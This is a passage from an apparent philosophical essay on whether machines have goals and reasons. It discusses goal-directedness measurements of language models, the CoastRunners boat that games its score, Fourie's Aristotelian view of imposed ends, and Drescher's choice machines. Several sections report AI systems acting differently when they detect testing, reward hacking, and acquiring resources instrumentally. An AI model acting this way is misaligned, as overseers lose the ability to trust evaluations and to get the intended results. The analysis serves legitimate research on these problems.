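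Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something else. They give a language model a goal and ask how much of its ability it uses to achieve it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is inexact. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres and the model's average 16, but the model's would average 17 if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 1/2. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task could still score 1.

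Most of the models tested in the spring of 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them. These models are no longer the most capable.

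Gemini's remark makes it look like the man who went to bed without setting his alarm, but Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the tower badly, or pursuing both the tower and brevity quite well. The researchers chose the goal themselves, so their measure can't distinguish between these cases.

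More recent work tries to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests what an agent can do, changes its surroundings to see whether it still pursues the same goal, and examines its internal representations. This is a reasonable response to the problem of the mouse, since a single kind of evidence usually fits several possible goals. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that language models' choices fit stable preferences, but cautions that a utility function can summarize choices without explaining what inside the model produces them. It also suggests that a model might act on internal distinctions that don't match human categories such as deception or self-preservation, in which case we might be looking for the wrong goals.

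Behaviour is even weaker evidence when a system can tell that someone is testing it, just as an employee who steals may act honestly while he knows a camera is on. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that standard methods for inferring goals assume that a system acts the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data on it. If it behaves differently during tests, a limited number of tests may not reveal its aims.

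### The boat that went in circles

These problems matter in practice when a trained system does something its designers didn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a case that OpenAI reported in 2016. Researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

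The program failed completely at its designers' purpose but scored better than people do on the training signal. On an account of function like Millikan's, it probably also succeeded, because training kept the circling behaviour for the points it earned. So the boat's function differs from its designers' purpose, though the two match for most thermostats.

It is harder to say what the program itself was aiming at. Its behaviour fits the aim of getting points, hitting targets, or steering left in that lagoon. The engineers could test these possibilities by changing the game after training. If they stopped giving points for targets and the boat kept hitting them, it was not aiming at points. If they removed the targets and it kept circling in empty water, it was probably not aiming at targets either, and we might doubt that it had any aim beyond the movements themselves.

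An engineer who says "The boat should have finished the race" can be right relative to what she wanted, even if nothing in the program represented finishing. She might also say that her team should have rewarded progress round the course. This criticizes the team by its own aims, and the team is the clearest example in the story of choosing a means that did not serve the end.

### Imposed ends

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, holds that artefacts have only the ends that people impose on them. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that natural things, unlike artefacts, have a source of change within themselves. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on only because people make and use it that way. Fourie thinks that advanced AI systems, like the bed, get their ends from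 design, training and use.

Fourie allows that people may impose several ends on one system, which can conflict. A company may want one thing from a system, while the system's training rewards another and its users ask for a third. An artefact can therefore fail to do what people intended while still working according to its actual structure. The boat fits this description. On Fourie's view, it had no aim of its own that conflicted with its designers' purpose, only a training objective that they had also given it.

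But where an end came from doesn't settle whose end it is now. Suppose the nephew hates his uncle only because his mother spent years teaching him to. The hatred is still his, even though she imposed it, and we would judge his plans by it. Fourie could reply that the nephew, unlike the boat, is a living thing with natural ends of his own. That difference is real, but it isn't clear why a system must have natural ends to have acquired ones. If a machine kept pursuing a goal after its makers had died and everyone else had forgotten what it was for, it would be strange to say that the goal was still only theirs.

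Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be true for a given end to come about. A bed, for example, must be stable and roughly flat for people to sleep on it. Similarly, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and then give it few resources, it may have to acquire more, even though nobody told it to. Fourie concludes that people should manage such tendencies, for example by making systems plan less far ahead, rather than expect to remove them all like bugs. But "necessary" is often too strong, since extra resources may not even be useful for a modest goal, as Sharadin's stick of gum example shows.

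The "must" in "the bed must be flat" expresses a fact about beds and sleep, not an instruction to the bed, and only a carpenter can act on it. A machine that can work out for itself what its end requires seems different.

### A mechanical chooser

Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), argues that a machine can make real choices even if physical laws determine everything it does. He distinguishes machines that respond to each situation by a fixed rule, such as a thermostat, from what he calls choice machines. A choice machine considers several actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the one whose outcome it ranks highest.

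On this sort of account, a choice machine should do whatever would in fact best achieve its goals. This holds even if the machine was always going to take one particular action, because "should" concerns what would happen if it took each available action. Finlay similarly ignores what an agent is disposed to do. Drescher tries to extend this account to ethics by arguing that it can make sense to act as one would want others in a similar position to act, even when doing so will not cause them to. That step is much more controversial than the claim about means and ends.

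*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a simple chooser of this kind that has to decide whether to give a sick woman penicillin. The chooser assigns a value of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and it puts her probability of living at 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected values are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so it gives her the drug.

The machine in this example would fail by its own aims if someone had swapped the two probabilities by mistake. It would calculate 0.3 for giving the woman penicillin and 0.9 for withholding it, so it would withhold the penicillin. Now imagine a second machine with the correct probabilities but the opposite values, 0 for her living and 1 for her dying. It would calculate 0.1 for giving her penicillin and 0.7 for withholding it. Both machines would withhold the penicillin, but only the first would be making a mistake by its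 own aims.

We can tell the machines apart because each stores its values separately from its beliefs, and we know which is which. If we correct the mistaken machine's probabilities, it will give her the drug. Few real systems separate values from beliefs this clearly. A trained network may not have any part that contains only its values, in which case we must again infer them from its behavior and whatever we can understand of its internals.

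### From standards to reasons

The thermostat by the lamp falls short of a standard if its function is to heat the room. But like the jammed guillotine, it has no reason to do better, whether the standard comes from feedback, function or its designer's purpose. Dennett's approach doesn't change this, because a way of predicting what a thing will do can be useful without giving that thing any reasons.

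The penicillin machine comes closer to having reasons, because it uses its standard to decide what to do. When we say that it should give the drug, we are correcting the machine's own calculation. A Humean might accept that it has a reason to give the drug if the numbers it assigns to outcomes amount to wanting something. That is far from certain, and Drescher's account of choice does not settle it. A Kantian would ask whether the machine commits itself to its end or simply picks the highest number.

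An objectivist will point to the machine that values the woman's death. By Drescher's standard, the machine should withhold the drug, but the objectivist thinks it has no reason to let her die.
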